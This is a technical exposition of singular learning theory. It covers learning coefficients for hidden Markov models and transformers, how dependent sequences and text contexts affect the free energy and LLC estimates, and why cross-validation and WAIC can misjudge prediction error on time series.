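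In the general two-state model, each state has its own exit probability and its own output probability, giving four parameters. The overall share of +1 outputs becomes one ordinary direction, which adds 1/2 to λ. The result is λ = 3/4 for sequences of length two or more, compared with d/2 = 2.

### Theorems for many independent sequences

*Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2003) uses Watanabe's algebraic method to derive the asymptotic order of an HMM's stochastic complexity, also called the free energy. The abstract does not specify the sampling scheme, but the method rests on a theorem that *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) states for independent samples with a product likelihood. The 2006 paper also lists HMMs among the singular models and cites Watanabe's work with Yamazaki. Each sample is therefore probably a complete sequence,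 and n is the number of sequences. Applying the result to a single recording of n steps would require a different theorem.

Hosino, Watanabe and Watanabe studied a common approximation that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution (*Stochastic complexity of variational Bayesian hidden Markov models*, 2005). They found that, under some conditions on the prior, the approximate free energy of an HMM with redundant states is much smaller than that of an identifiable model, one in which different parameters always give different predictions. The approximate free energy is never below the exact free energy, so the exact free energy must be small as well.

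The coefficients are known exactly for a related family of models. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (Rusakov and Geiger, 2005) derives a closed formula, different from BIC, for models in which one hidden binary variable influences several binary features. *An Asymptotic Behaviour of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2011) extends it to trees. A general Markov model is a tree of binary variables, not a time series. Each variable depends only on its parent, and only the leaves are observed. Biologists use such trees to model evolution, with living species at the leaves and extinct ancestors inside.

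Zwiernik assumes a random sample of N leaf vectors and proves that the zeros in the covariance matrix of the leaves determine the coefficient of log N. If no covariance is zero, the coefficient is half the number of parameters, which is (n_v + n_e)/2 for a tree with n_v nodes and n_e edges. A tree with four leaves and two inner nodes has six nodes and five edges, so its coefficient is 11/2. This falls to 9/2 if one leaf is independent of the other three, and to 3 if all four leaves are independent, in which case a log log N term can also appear.

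The hidden states and outputs of an HMM run of length four form a tree, with the hidden states as the trunk and the outputs as the leaves. Summing over the hidden states at the two ends, which have only two neighbours each, leaves the tree with four leaves and two inner nodes. But a tree model gives every edge its own parameters, 11 in total, while the two-state HMM uses the same four at every step. When the data are fair coin flips, the coefficient is 3 for the tree and 3/4 for the HMM. So Zwiernik's theorem does not give the HMM's coefficient even for independent sequences of length four, and it does not apply to one long sequence.

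### One growing sequence

For a single sequence, the excess loss is the relative entropy rate, which is the limit, as n grows, of 1/n times the relative entropy between the true and modelled distributions of the first n outputs. Hironaka's theorem applies only if this limit is an analytic function of the parameters, which is not obvious because a limit of analytic functions need not be analytic. *Analyticity of Entropy Rates of Continuous-State Hidden Markov Models* (2018) studies this question for models with continuous hidden states.

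In the symmetric coin example, one can derive the whole formula for a single sequence. Given the tosses so far, the model's estimate m_t of the current hidden state is a number between −1 and 1, and its prediction for the next toss has mean 4ab m_t. With a and b between −¼ and ¼, each update multiplies the effect of older tosses by a factor below one, and |m_t| never exceeds 4|b|. The predicted mean therefore has absolute value at most 16|a|b². For small b, the average extra loss per toss is about 32a²b⁴/(1 − 4a²), which has the same exponents as before.

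Since the coin is fair, each toss has mean zero whatever came before, and the noise is again a sum of martingale differences. Every term contains the factor ab², and because the estimate forgets the past exponentially fast and depends smoothly on a and b, the noise is at most a bounded random multiple of √(nK) for all parameters at once. The argument for a visible chain then applies:

F_n = n log 2 + ¼ log n + O_P(1).

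The penalty λ log n is 3.5 for a million tosses in one sequence. Splitting the same tosses into half a million pairs and treating the pairs as independent gives 3.3. The difference is the constant ¼ log 2, which belongs to the bounded term.

### Chains that almost never switch

The derivation depends on the bounds on a. If a can come arbitrarily close to ½, the model includes hidden chains that stay in one state for thousands of steps, and the bounds on m_t and the noise no longer hold.

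For small b, the random part of the log-likelihood ratio is approximately a weighted sum of products of tosses, where tosses j steps apart have weight 4b²(2a)^j. Divided by its standard deviation, this sum is close to a standard normal variable for each fixed a. The variable depends on different patterns in the data for different values of a, and the variables for 2a = 0.99 and 2a = 0.9999 have a correlation of only about 0.2. The number of these nearly unrelated memory lengths grows roughly in proportion to log n, so the largest of the variables keeps growing. Given enough tosses of a fair coin, some slowly switching chain will therefore appear to fit them better than a fair coin does, by any chosen margin.

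This rough argument agrees with a theorem in *The likelihood ratio test for the number of components in a mixture* (Gassiat and Keribin, 2000). The paper compares the maximized likelihood of a two-state HMM on a single sequence with that of a model that treats the observations as i.i.d. In regular problems, twice the logarithm of this likelihood ratio converges to a chi-squared distribution. Gassiat and Keribin prove that here it tends to infinity in probability, even when the observations are i.i.d.

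The free energy formula can still hold when the maximum grows without bound, because the free energy depends on an average over the prior. If the data come from the true process, the likelihood ratio of any fixed parameter to the truth has expected value one. By Markov's inequality, a set of parameters with prior probability δ therefore adds at most order δ to the integral. In the coin example, the good parameters contribute about n^(−1/4), so chains that almost never switch cannot change λ if their prior probability is much smaller than that. Whether their probability is that small depends on the prior, and moderately slow chains need a finer estimate.

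### What the posterior does with too many states

Gassiat and Rousseau (2014), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models with unknown number*, make such a comparison for general finite HMMs observed as one long sequence of n outputs. They measure how far a parameter's predictions for a few consecutive outputs are from the truth, then multiply this distance by a number that approaches zero as the hidden chain approaches one that gets stuck. The posterior concentrates where the product is at most of order √(log n / n). It might therefore keep some weight on parameters that predict badly if their chains are close to getting stuck.

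To exclude this, they require a prior that makes small transition probabilities unlikely. Each row of the transition matrix has a Dirichlet prior, whose density behaves like q^(α−1) when a transition probability q is small. If the α's of one row add up to more than d, the distance itself shrinks like a power of n, without the multiplying number. With two states and one output parameter each, d is 4. The uniform prior has a sum of 2 and fails the condition. A sum of 8 satisfies it and guarantees a distance of order n^(−1/4) log n. Under the same condition on the prior and a further condition on the output distributions, they construct an estimator of the number of hidden states that converges to the correct number. They believe this is the first such consistency result for a Bayesian method.

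The threshold is d because Gassiat and Rousseau bound the contribution of the good parameters from below by n^(−d/2), its value in a regular model. In a singular model the contribution should be larger, closer to n^(−λ), and replacing d/2 by λ would lower the threshold from d to 2λ.

Their most detailed theorem, which covers independent observations and two hidden states with r output parameters each, supports this guess. If the exponents of the prior all exceed 3r/4, the posterior merges the two states instead of emptying one, and their output parameters approach the true value at rate n^(−1/4). A volume calculation for independent sequences of fixed length gives λ = 3r/4 for merged states. K is quadratic in the mean of the output parameters, which contributes r/2, and grows as the fourth power of their difference, which contributes r/4. The α's that control how often the chain leaves its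 two states then have to add up to more than 3r/2, which is 2λ. Coin tosses fail a condition of this theorem, since a mixture of two coins is equivalent to a single coin, but Poisson counts satisfy it.

### The missing theorem

A single sequence causes less trouble when no state is redundant. Gassiat and Rousseau cite a theorem of de Gunst and Shcherbakova that the posterior is approximately normal if the number of states is known, which corresponds to the regular coefficient d/2. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) gives a matching lower bound on redundancy, the extra code length that even the best code needs for the least favourable k-state truth. For one sequence of length n, the redundancy of k-state HMMs is at least of order k² log n once n is larger than some power of k. This is the expected order, since a k-state HMM has k(k − 1) transition parameters.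 Because the bound concerns the least favourable truth, the penalty could still be much smaller when the truth has fewer than k states.

These results do not determine the learning coefficient λ for a single long sequence from a process with fewer states than the model. The algebraic theorems give exact values of λ, but only for independent samples. The theorems of Gassiat and Rousseau apply to a single long sequence of this kind and show where the posterior concentrates, but they give only an upper bound on the free energy, with the coefficient of a regular model.

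A proof would have to control the slowly switching chains for ordinary priors. It would also have to show that the relative entropy rate has the same λ as the relative entropy of some finite sequence of outputs, so that algebraic results for short sequences apply to the rate. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (2021) contains part of that comparison for HMMs close to independent data. It constructs a distance between parameters that is equivalent to the distance between distributions of three consecutive outputs, and uses it to bound the relative entropy rate from above in part of the parameter space. Showing that λ is the same would also require a lower bound.

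Practitioners meet the same problem when they choose the number of states. Chen, Fuh and Kao (2025) use the marginal likelihood to make this choice in *Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood*. They describe this problem as "yet to be satisfactorily solved", especially when the outputs are normal with a different covariance in each state.

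## Transformers trained to predict the next token

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current large language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities can depend on all the earlier tokens. The theorem for independent samples can still apply if each sample is a whole block of text rather than a single token.

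### The likelihood of a context

Engineers cut the training text into blocks of fixed length, called contexts. In autoregressive training, the network predicts each token in a context from the true tokens before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. A mask blocks information from later tokens, so the network can make all the predictions for a context in one pass. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

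For a context x_1, ..., x_T, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x_1, ..., x_T | w) = q(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1, w) × ... × p(x_T | x_1, ..., x_(T−1), w).

The network does not predict the first token, so the probability of that token comes from the true distribution q. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x_1, ..., x_T | w) = Σ_k −log p(x_(k+1) | x_1, ..., x_k, w) − log q(x_1), with k running from 1 to T − 1.

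The sum on the right is the ordinary training loss, added up over the context, and the last term does not depend on w. A transformer trained on next tokens is therefore fitting the distribution of whole contexts by maximum likelihood, as Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. If the network gives the second token of a three-token context a probability of 0.1 and the third a probability of 0.2, the two losses are 2.3 and 1.6. Their total, 3.9, is −log 0.02, the loss for predicting both tokens together. It is just as accurate to say that the network learns to predict the second half of each context from the first half.

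Each context is one sample, so the dependence between its tokens is within a sample. As with separate output sequences from a hidden Markov model, the i.i.d. theorem applies if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, with n as the number of contexts. The theorem still applies if a single endless text would be non-ergodic, because a new topic and author are drawn for each context.

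In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) call the i.i.d. assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. But for the loss in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, they consider it reasonable to treat each chunk of text as one data point if the data-loading process feeds the chunks in independently.

### Counting contexts and counting tokens

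A training set of 10^9 tokens split into contexts of 1,024 tokens has about 977,000 samples, one per context. The theorem's log n is therefore 13.8, rather than the 20.7 obtained by counting each token as a sample. With λ = 100, λ log n is about 1,380 instead of 2,070.

The learner's penalty is the same whether we count tokens or contexts of 1,024 tokens. As when a sequence of tosses was split into pairs, λ log n changes only by a constant, here λ log 1,024 or 6.9λ, which belongs to the bounded term. Suppose that every token is a toss of a fair coin, and that the model gives a 1 the probability ½ + θ, with a uniform prior on θ from −½ to ½. Leaving out the noise, the penalty for 10^9 tosses is 10.1, however we group them. Counting tosses gives a λ log n of 10.4 and a constant of −0.2, while counting contexts gives 6.9 and 3.2.

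The choice between counting contexts and counting tokens does matter if the bounded term is dropped, as it is in the Bayesian information criterion. Suppose one network has λ = 500 and another has λ = 300, and the first has a total loss 3,500 nats lower. If we count contexts, the first network's extra penalty is 200 × 13.8 = 2,760 nats, so its loss plus penalty is lower. If we count tokens, the extra penalty is 200 × 20.7 = 4,140 nats, and the second network has the lower sum. The theorem does not determine which network should be preferred, because it does not give the size of the bounded terms. In the coin example, the token count comes much closer to the true penalty, since every token carries information about the same parameter.

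Existing proofs are of little help in estimating that size. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code, which first describes a parameter and then the data, is longer than the ideal code by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. Their proof covers realisable cases and requires every parameter to give every possible outcome at least some fixed positive probability. If an outcome is a context of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability can be at most 50,000^(−1,024). The constants in the proof depend on the inverse of this probability and allow a bounded term of order 20,000λ, compared with a logarithmic term of 13.8λ. A proof that worked position by position would probably give far smaller constants.

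Grouping the tokens into contexts also does not justify the condition of relatively finite variance, which must be assumed separately for a transformer that cannot reproduce human text exactly.

### Summing and averaging over tokens

Training software usually reports the average loss per token rather than the sum over the context. For a context of 1,024 tokens, this divides the loss by 1,023, the number of predictions. As with the Markov chain, a constant factor in the excess loss leaves λ and m unchanged. When m = 1, this factor only multiplies the volume V(ε) by about 1,023^λ. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough parameter when the allowed error is halved, which is the same whether the error is summed or averaged.

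Averaging the loss does change the posterior. Since exp(−n × averaged loss) is the 1,023rd root of the likelihood, a posterior built from it is much flatter than the true one. This affects estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which depend on the weight β that the sampler gives to the data. The sampled parameters have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so the estimate describes how the volume grows at that scale rather than as ε goes to zero.

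A model with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose its averaged excess loss is 0.01θ² + θ⁴. Then λ is ½, because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. With nβ = 30 and the averaged loss, the samples spread so widely that the quartic term mostly determines the estimate, which is 0.26. With the summed loss and the same nβ, the samples stay closer to zero and the estimate is 0.41. Both estimates rise to 0.5 as nβ grows. An LLC estimate for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing nβ and whether the loss was summed or averaged.

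*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the averaged loss and raises the further concern that the LLC is defined for a negative log-likelihood, whereas this loss adds up predictions from overlapping beginnings of the same context. For language models, Chen and Murfet's derivation resolves this concern because the overlapping terms are the factors of one likelihood. The paper also considers a loss that draws a random length for each context and scores only the prediction at that point. If all lengths are equally likely, this loss has the same expected value as the averaged loss, so λ is the same and only the noise differs. The paper reports that the choice of loss has no significant effect on its estimates.

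### How real training sets are put together

Whether the contexts are independent depends on how q is defined. If a program draws contexts at random with replacement from a fixed training corpus, the draws are i.i.d., but q is then the distribution of contexts in that corpus, and a network can lower its expected loss by memorising documents. If q is the process by which people produce text, the whole corpus is one sample from q, and the contexts within it are not independent. The derivations below use the second definition because it is the one needed to study predictions on new text.

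A long document can fill many contexts, which share a topic, an author and many names. Shuffling does not make these contexts independent, because two pieces of the same novel remain related however far apart they are in the training order. The martingale argument for a Markov chain does not apply either, because the network predicts each new context without seeing the previous ones.

Each context on its own still has the distribution q, so the expected loss, K and λ do not change. To control the noise, we can treat whole documents as the samples. Suppose documents are independent and each fills at most c contexts. The log-likelihood ratio of a document is the sum of the ratios of its contexts, and the square of a sum of c terms is at most c times the sum of their squares. So if the relatively finite variance condition holds for contexts, it also holds for documents, with a larger constant.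 The i.i.d. theorem then applies with n equal to the number of documents. It gives the same λ and m, and counting contexts instead of documents changes only the bounded term.

Splitting documents into contexts increases the fluctuations. If every document fills 20 contexts, and the log-likelihood ratios of two contexts from the same document have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times that of independent contexts. An average over the 977,000 contexts is then as noisy as an average over about 204,000 independent ones. The argument fails if a single source, such as a website that fills millions of pages from one template, keeps a fixed share of the corpus as the corpus grows, because L_n may then not converge to L.

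Exact duplicates are the extreme form of this dependence. If every context occurs r times, the log-likelihood is r times that of the distinct contexts. For a fixed r this changes neither λ nor m, but the noise is that of a sample r times smaller. In a regular, realisable model with 200 parameters, λ is 100, and with fresh data the noise lowers the free energy by 100 nats on average. With four copies of every context, the noise lowers it by 400 nats on average. The posterior is then as narrow as it would be with n fresh samples, but its centre is the best fit to only n/4 distinct contexts.

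In real corpora, web pages repeat software licences and legal notices thousands of times, while most paragraphs occur once. If this copying is a stable feature of the source, it is part of q, and the contexts can still be independent. Removing the duplicates then changes q, and with it K, the best parameters and possibly λ.

Several passes over the same corpus have the same effect on a Bayesian posterior as exact duplicates. Hoogland and colleagues similarly note that setting the temperature parameter β to 2 would mean updating twice on each sample. Four passes over 250 million tokens amount to 977,000 contexts, of which 244,000 are distinct. With λ = 100, the term λ log n is 1,380 if n counts all contexts and 1,240 if it counts only distinct ones, and for a fixed number of passes the difference is again a constant. If the number of passes grows while the corpus stays the same, the noise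 grows in proportion to the number of passes, as it does when all n observations are copies of the first. The formula then fails for new text, but it can still hold for the loss on the corpus itself, which is the relevant loss under the first reading of q.

Many documents are too short to fill a context, so engineers pack several into one, with a separator token between them. This changes K even when the contexts remain independent, because the network may have to predict the start of one document after the end of an unrelated one. Suppose that a parameter a controls only how much the network uses text from before a separator, and that the loss on packed contexts is lowest at a = 0 and rises quadratically from there. Then a adds ½ to λ for packed contexts but nothing for contexts that hold a single document, where it has no effect. A mask that blocks attention across separators removes its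 effect in packed contexts too. Packing can also split a document across neighbouring contexts, which makes them dependent.

Increasing the context length during training changes the number of samples, the variability of each sample's loss, and the lowest possible loss. At 4,096 tokens per context, 10^9 tokens give only 244,000 samples, and each sample's loss is a sum over more tokens, so it varies more. For stationary data, the best achievable loss on the next observation never rises when the predictor sees more of the past (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025, *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*). It stops falling once the context covers m observations if the data come from a Markov process of order m, but for text it could keep falling as the context grows much longer.

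λ can rise too, just as the λ of the two-state hidden Markov model rose from ½ for pairs of outputs to 1 for triples. In a network that stores separate parameters for each position, those for position 2,000 have no effect on the loss until contexts become that long. In a realisable case with stationary data, one can find the λ of the whole run. Because the network cannot look ahead, its loss on the first 1,024 tokens of a long context is the same function of w as its loss on a short context. The excess loss K_long is therefore K_short plus terms that are never negative. If long contexts make up a fixed share s of all n samples, the total excess loss lies between s n K_long and n K_long, so λ and m are those of the long contexts. If the model cannot reproduce the data, the best parameters for short and for long contexts may differ, and the run becomes one with a changing data mixture.

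### Weak patterns and the effective distribution

Even when contexts are independent, text contains a huge number of rare patterns, and a network of limited size cannot learn them all. Chen and Murfet argue that practical LLC estimates do not reflect the weakest of these patterns.

They define patterns using a matrix of the conditional probabilities q(y|x), where x ranges over all sequences of k tokens and y over all continuations of l tokens, with one column for each x. They multiply each column by the square root of the probability of x and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by strength. Each component, called a mode, pairs a weighted set of sequences x with a weighted set of continuations y. If y always follows x and never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode, whose strength is the square root of the probability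 of x. Such a pair has strength 0.001 if it occurs once in a million places.

Modes from real text are less tidy. Chen and Murfet computed some from the Pile, a large public collection of text, but did not weight the columns. In one strong mode, the continuation is almost entirely "to", and the beginnings include "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Other modes consist of closing brackets or line breaks.

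Dropping all modes below some cutoff leaves a simplified matrix, which can contain negative numbers. Chen and Murfet therefore take the genuine probability distribution that is closest to q, measured by relative entropy, among those built from the remaining modes. They call it the effective true distribution. Their theorem compares two runs of the sampler used for LLC estimation, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. Both runs start at the same trained network and use the same noise, but one receives data from q and the other from the effective distribution. With a constant step size and large enough samples and batches, the two LLC estimates differ with high probability by less than about

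nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

γ is the strength of the Gaussian term that holds the samples near the network's parameters. Q and M limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. The theorem assumes that, at every point the sampler visits, replacing q by the effective distribution changes the gradient of the expected loss by less than A and the expected loss by less than B.

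For the language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the theorem requires M to be below 30. They could find no measurements of M for large transformers, but a small image network with 270,000 parameters had a largest curvature of about 150, five times the limit. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120. Training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters suggest that Q is below 10. If M were 20 and Q were 10, the difference would be less than 10A + 20B.

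The result depends mainly on how small A and B are in a real network, and Chen and Murfet give plausibility arguments that both are small. A network that has run out of capacity to memorise word pairs should have almost no gradient towards learning more of them, which would make A small. The argument for a small B relies on long contexts and treats each weak mode as if it were a single exclusive pair. They also acknowledge that the proof may need large batches, whereas SGLD is meant to use small ones.

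The theorem concerns estimates of λ and does not change λ itself. A rare pattern that adds 10^(−6) θ² to the excess loss can contribute ½ to λ, but it won't show up in an estimate until nβ is around a million. The example of 0.01θ² + θ⁴ shows the same effect for one parameter. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the temperature as a control on resolution, since raising nβ makes weaker modes detectable. The idea may also explain why LLC estimation works at all on language models, which are unlikely to be at a minimum of the true expected loss but may be close to a minimum of the effective loss. Chen and Murfet say that their results do not completely resolve this.

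If they are right, dependence between contexts should do less harm to LLC estimates than to the free energy. A strong pattern such as "in order to" occurs in a great many documents, so the corpus gives an accurate estimate of its frequency even when contexts from the same document are dependent.

### Measuring the LLC during training

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on a filtered part of the Pile and estimated its LLC at many points during training. Each estimate used 20 SGLD runs of 200 steps on batches of 100 contexts. The usual choice, β = 1/log n, made the sampler hard to run, so they replaced n with the batch size, which gave nβ = 100/log 100, or about 22.

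Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into five stages at the points where the LLC curve was briefly flat. In the first 900 steps, the network learned which token tends to follow which, and came within 0.3 nats of the best prediction possible from the current token alone. From then until step 6,500, it learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use the position of each token. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, across two stages, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the context and predicts the token that followed it. They found no notable change in the last stage.

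The LLC fell during the first of the two stages in which the circuit formed. In the standard account of Bayesian learning, the posterior moves to more accurate and more complex regions as n grows, so the account describes only increases in the LLC. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

They assume that the contexts are drawn from one fixed distribution. They took the SGLD batches from a separate set of a million lines of the same filtered corpus, so the estimates at all checkpoints refer to the same K, and changes in the curve come from changes in the network. They also used the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother but gives all its points the same sampling error. Similar stages appeared when they retrained from other random initializations. Contexts are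 the natural samples here because tokens in the same context depend on each other, and the induction circuit is useful only because of that dependence.

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether networks with a higher LLC are harder to compress, using much larger networks, the Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main compression method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of rounding intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token, and compared it with the estimated LLC. They estimated the LLC with contexts of 2,048 tokens, batches of 32, nβ = 30 and four SGLD runs of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

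The relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² values of 0.98 and above. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the study excludes all those after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable there. Other methods gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the size needed mostly rose with the LLC but levelled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the loss curves were too rugged to compare with the LLC.

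The high R² values are weaker evidence than they look. In most of the models, the LLC and the number of rounding intervals needed both rise steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives curves of similar shape. Two quantities that both rise smoothly during one run will be strongly correlated whether or not one explains the other. All Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so the different sizes are not independent tests with respect to the data.

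The size of the effect does not fit the theory either. Urdshals and colleagues derive that the number of bits needed per weight should grow by log₂(1/ε)/d for each unit of LLC, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed increase in loss. For ε = 0.5 and 6.9 billion parameters, an increase of 100 in the LLC should add about 0.00000001 bits per weight, which is far too little to notice. The formula could explain the measured relation only if the true LLC were many orders of magnitude larger than the estimates, which are in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks as one of the problems with current LLC estimation.

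The temperature probably accounts for part of the gap. By the estimator's formula, an LLC of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled networks have an average loss 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained one. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. Samples this poor come from a wide region around the network, while λ is defined in the limit of very small excess loss.

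The evidence that SGLD works is better where the right answer is known. Furman and Lau tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together and for which Miki Aoyagi has derived exact learning coefficients. The estimates matched the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. In small nonlinear networks, with data sets of 100 to 100,000 samples, SGLD also agreed with a slower method that uses all the data at every step. The data for these small networks were synthetic, independent and realisable, so this comparison does not test the assumption that contexts of real text are independent.

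Urdshals and colleagues limit their claims to the loss in pretraining. Treating contexts as samples does not explain what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also does not cover most tests of a model's abilities, which depend on the probability of a long answer given a particular prompt rather than the average loss over blocks of internet text. They think it plausible that the loss and the LLC remain informative in these cases, but consider the question open in both theory and experiment.

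## Prediction error and model comparison on time series

The free energy measures loss over a whole data set, but someone who fits a model to a time series usually wants to know how well it will predict future observations. For i.i.d. samples, the expected excess loss on a new sample is about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a time series, a similar result often holds for the next observation but can be far off for a new series from the same source. The standard estimates of prediction error can be wrong in both cases.

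### Free energy as a sum of one-step losses

Let Z_t be the likelihood of the first t observations averaged over the prior, so that F_t = −log Z_t. The learner's probability for X_t, given everything before it, is the average of p(X_t | X_1, ..., X_(t−1), w) over the posterior after t − 1 steps. By Bayes' rule this average equals Z_t / Z_(t−1), so the log loss at step t is F_t − F_(t−1). Adding up the steps, with F_0 = 0, gives

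F_n = Σ_t −log p(X_t | X_1, ..., X_(t−1)).

The derivation makes no assumption about the process that produced the data. It only requires a model that assigns a probability to each observation given the earlier ones.

If the free energy formula holds with m = 1, the learner's total excess loss over n steps is therefore λ log n plus a bounded term. An excess of λ/t at each step t would give this total, because the sum of 1/t up to n is about log n, but other sequences would too. For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin of unknown bias on odd steps and a coin known to be fair on even steps. Then λ = ½, and the total excess loss grows like ½ log n. The excess loss at step n is about 1/n when n is odd and zero when n is even, so λ/n = 0.5/n is correct only as an average over odd and even steps.

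The sum also explains why the free energy and the prediction error can favour different models. Suppose the two regions in the earlier example are separate models, one with λ = 5 and the other with λ = 20. The λ = 20 model has the lower expected loss on a new i.i.d. sample from n = 1,500 onwards, but the λ = 5 model has the lower free energy until n is about 14,000, because the free energy of the λ = 20 model still includes the losses from its poor early predictions.

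### The next step and a fresh sequence

With dependent data, F_(n+1) − F_n measures only the loss on the next step, which can be much smaller than the loss on a fresh sequence.

An example is the misspecified chain from the discussion of Markov data, which repeats its last value with probability 0.95 while the model treats the values as independent. There λ is ½, and θ is the amount by which the probability of a 1 exceeds ½. The learner's estimate of θ is roughly the share of ones minus ½, and its variance is 19/(4n), 19 times the variance for independent tosses. Since K is about 2θ², the expected excess loss on a value from a fresh sequence is about 9.5/n.

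The expected excess loss on the next step is 0.5/n, which equals λ/n. If the last few values were ones, they have pushed the estimate up slightly, and the next value is also likely to be a one. This correlation reduces the expected loss by 9/n compared with a fresh sequence. The reduction is smaller for later values, so the excess loss is 6.0/n ten steps ahead and almost 9.5/n fifty steps ahead. The learning coefficient therefore gives the correct error for the next step, but the error on a fresh sequence is 19 times larger.

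The two errors can also differ when the model is correct, if the run is short. Suppose each room in the earlier example of two visible rooms with a door has its own coin. The true probability of heads is 0.9 in both, but the learner starts with a uniform prior for each coin, so λ = 1. After 1,000 steps, about 90% of runs have not yet left room A, and in these the expected excess loss on the next toss is about 0.0005. A toss from a fresh run is in room B half the time, where a learner that has seen only room A still predicts heads with probability ½. Its expected excess loss on a toss from a fresh run is therefore 0.18, while λ/n is 0.001.

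If the run is long enough to visit both rooms many times, the excess error averaged over a fresh run approaches λ/n, but the error on the next step still depends on the current room. If the process spends a tenth of its time in room B, the excess error is about 5/n there and 0.56/n in room A.

### Cross-validation, WAIC and the singular fluctuation

Nobody can compute the expected loss on new data without knowing the true distribution, so statisticians estimate it from the training sample. The training loss T_n is the average of −log p(X_i | X_1, ..., X_n), where p is the predictive distribution, the average of the model over the posterior. It is too optimistic, because each sample has already influenced the posterior that predicts it. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) predicts each X_i from the other n − 1 samples and averages the losses. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC)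 adds a correction to the training loss instead:

WAIC = T_n + V/n, with V = Σ_i Var_w[log p(X_i|w)].

The variance is taken over the posterior, and V is called the functional variance. As n grows, half of its expected value approaches a constant ν, called the singular fluctuation. For i.i.d. data under the theory's other conditions, the expected training loss is about L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n, and the expected loss on a new sample is about L(w₀) + λ/n. The difference is 2ν/n, which V/n estimates. In regular, realisable cases λ and ν are both d/2, but in singular cases they can differ.

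LOO and WAIC are closely related. Watanabe (2015), in *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design*, writes both in terms of one function,

F(α) = (1/n) Σ_i log E_w[p(X_i|w)^α],

where E_w is the average over the posterior. The training loss is −F(1), LOO is F(−1), and WAIC is −F(1) + F''(0). A Taylor expansion around α = 0 shows that LOO and WAIC differ by about F''''(0)/12. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010), this fourth derivative is of order 1/n² for i.i.d. samples, even if the model is singular.

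Both are correct on average, but for a single data set they tend to be too low when the true loss is high, and too high when it is low. The same paper proves that the excess loss on new data and the excess measured by LOO add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. In Watanabe's matrix experiment with 200 samples, the two excesses each averaged about 0.12, with standard deviations of about 0.025. The root mean square difference between them was 0.049, nearly the sum of the two standard deviations, because one was high when the other was low.

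### Where the justification needs separate samples

The LOO formula F(−1) relies on the product likelihood. Dividing the posterior by p(X_i|w) removes X_i completely if that is the only factor containing it. In a time series model, X_t also appears as a condition in the factors for later observations. Dividing by the factor that predicts X_t therefore removes that prediction, but X_t still influences the posterior through the later factors.

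Even if we remove X_t properly, predicting it from the values on both sides is easier than forecasting it. For the chain that repeats its previous value with probability 0.95, the best forecast from the past has an expected loss of 0.199. Using the next value as well can reduce this to 0.083. A model that fills gaps well may not be the best at forecasting.

The proof that LOO is correct on average also uses independence directly. Watanabe's 2010 paper states that the expected LOO loss on n samples equals the expected loss on new data after training on n − 1 samples. This holds because the omitted sample is independent of the others and has the same distribution as a new one. In a time series, the omitted sample usually depends on its neighbours, which remain in the training set.

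WAIC's correction also relies on independence, although WAIC does not leave any data out. The gap between the training loss and the loss on new data depends on the random error in L_n near the best parameter. For i.i.d. samples, the variance of this error is a sum of contributions from single samples, so a sum of single-sample variances such as V can estimate the gap. With dependent data, the covariances between steps also contribute. In the misspecified chain, V is about 1, but the gap is 19/n. WAIC and LOO both estimate the expected excess loss as −8.5/n, while the true value is 0.5/n for the next step and 9.5/n for a fresh sequence. With 10,000 observations, WAIC underestimates the loss on a fresh sequence by 0.0018 on average, although λ/n is only 0.00005.

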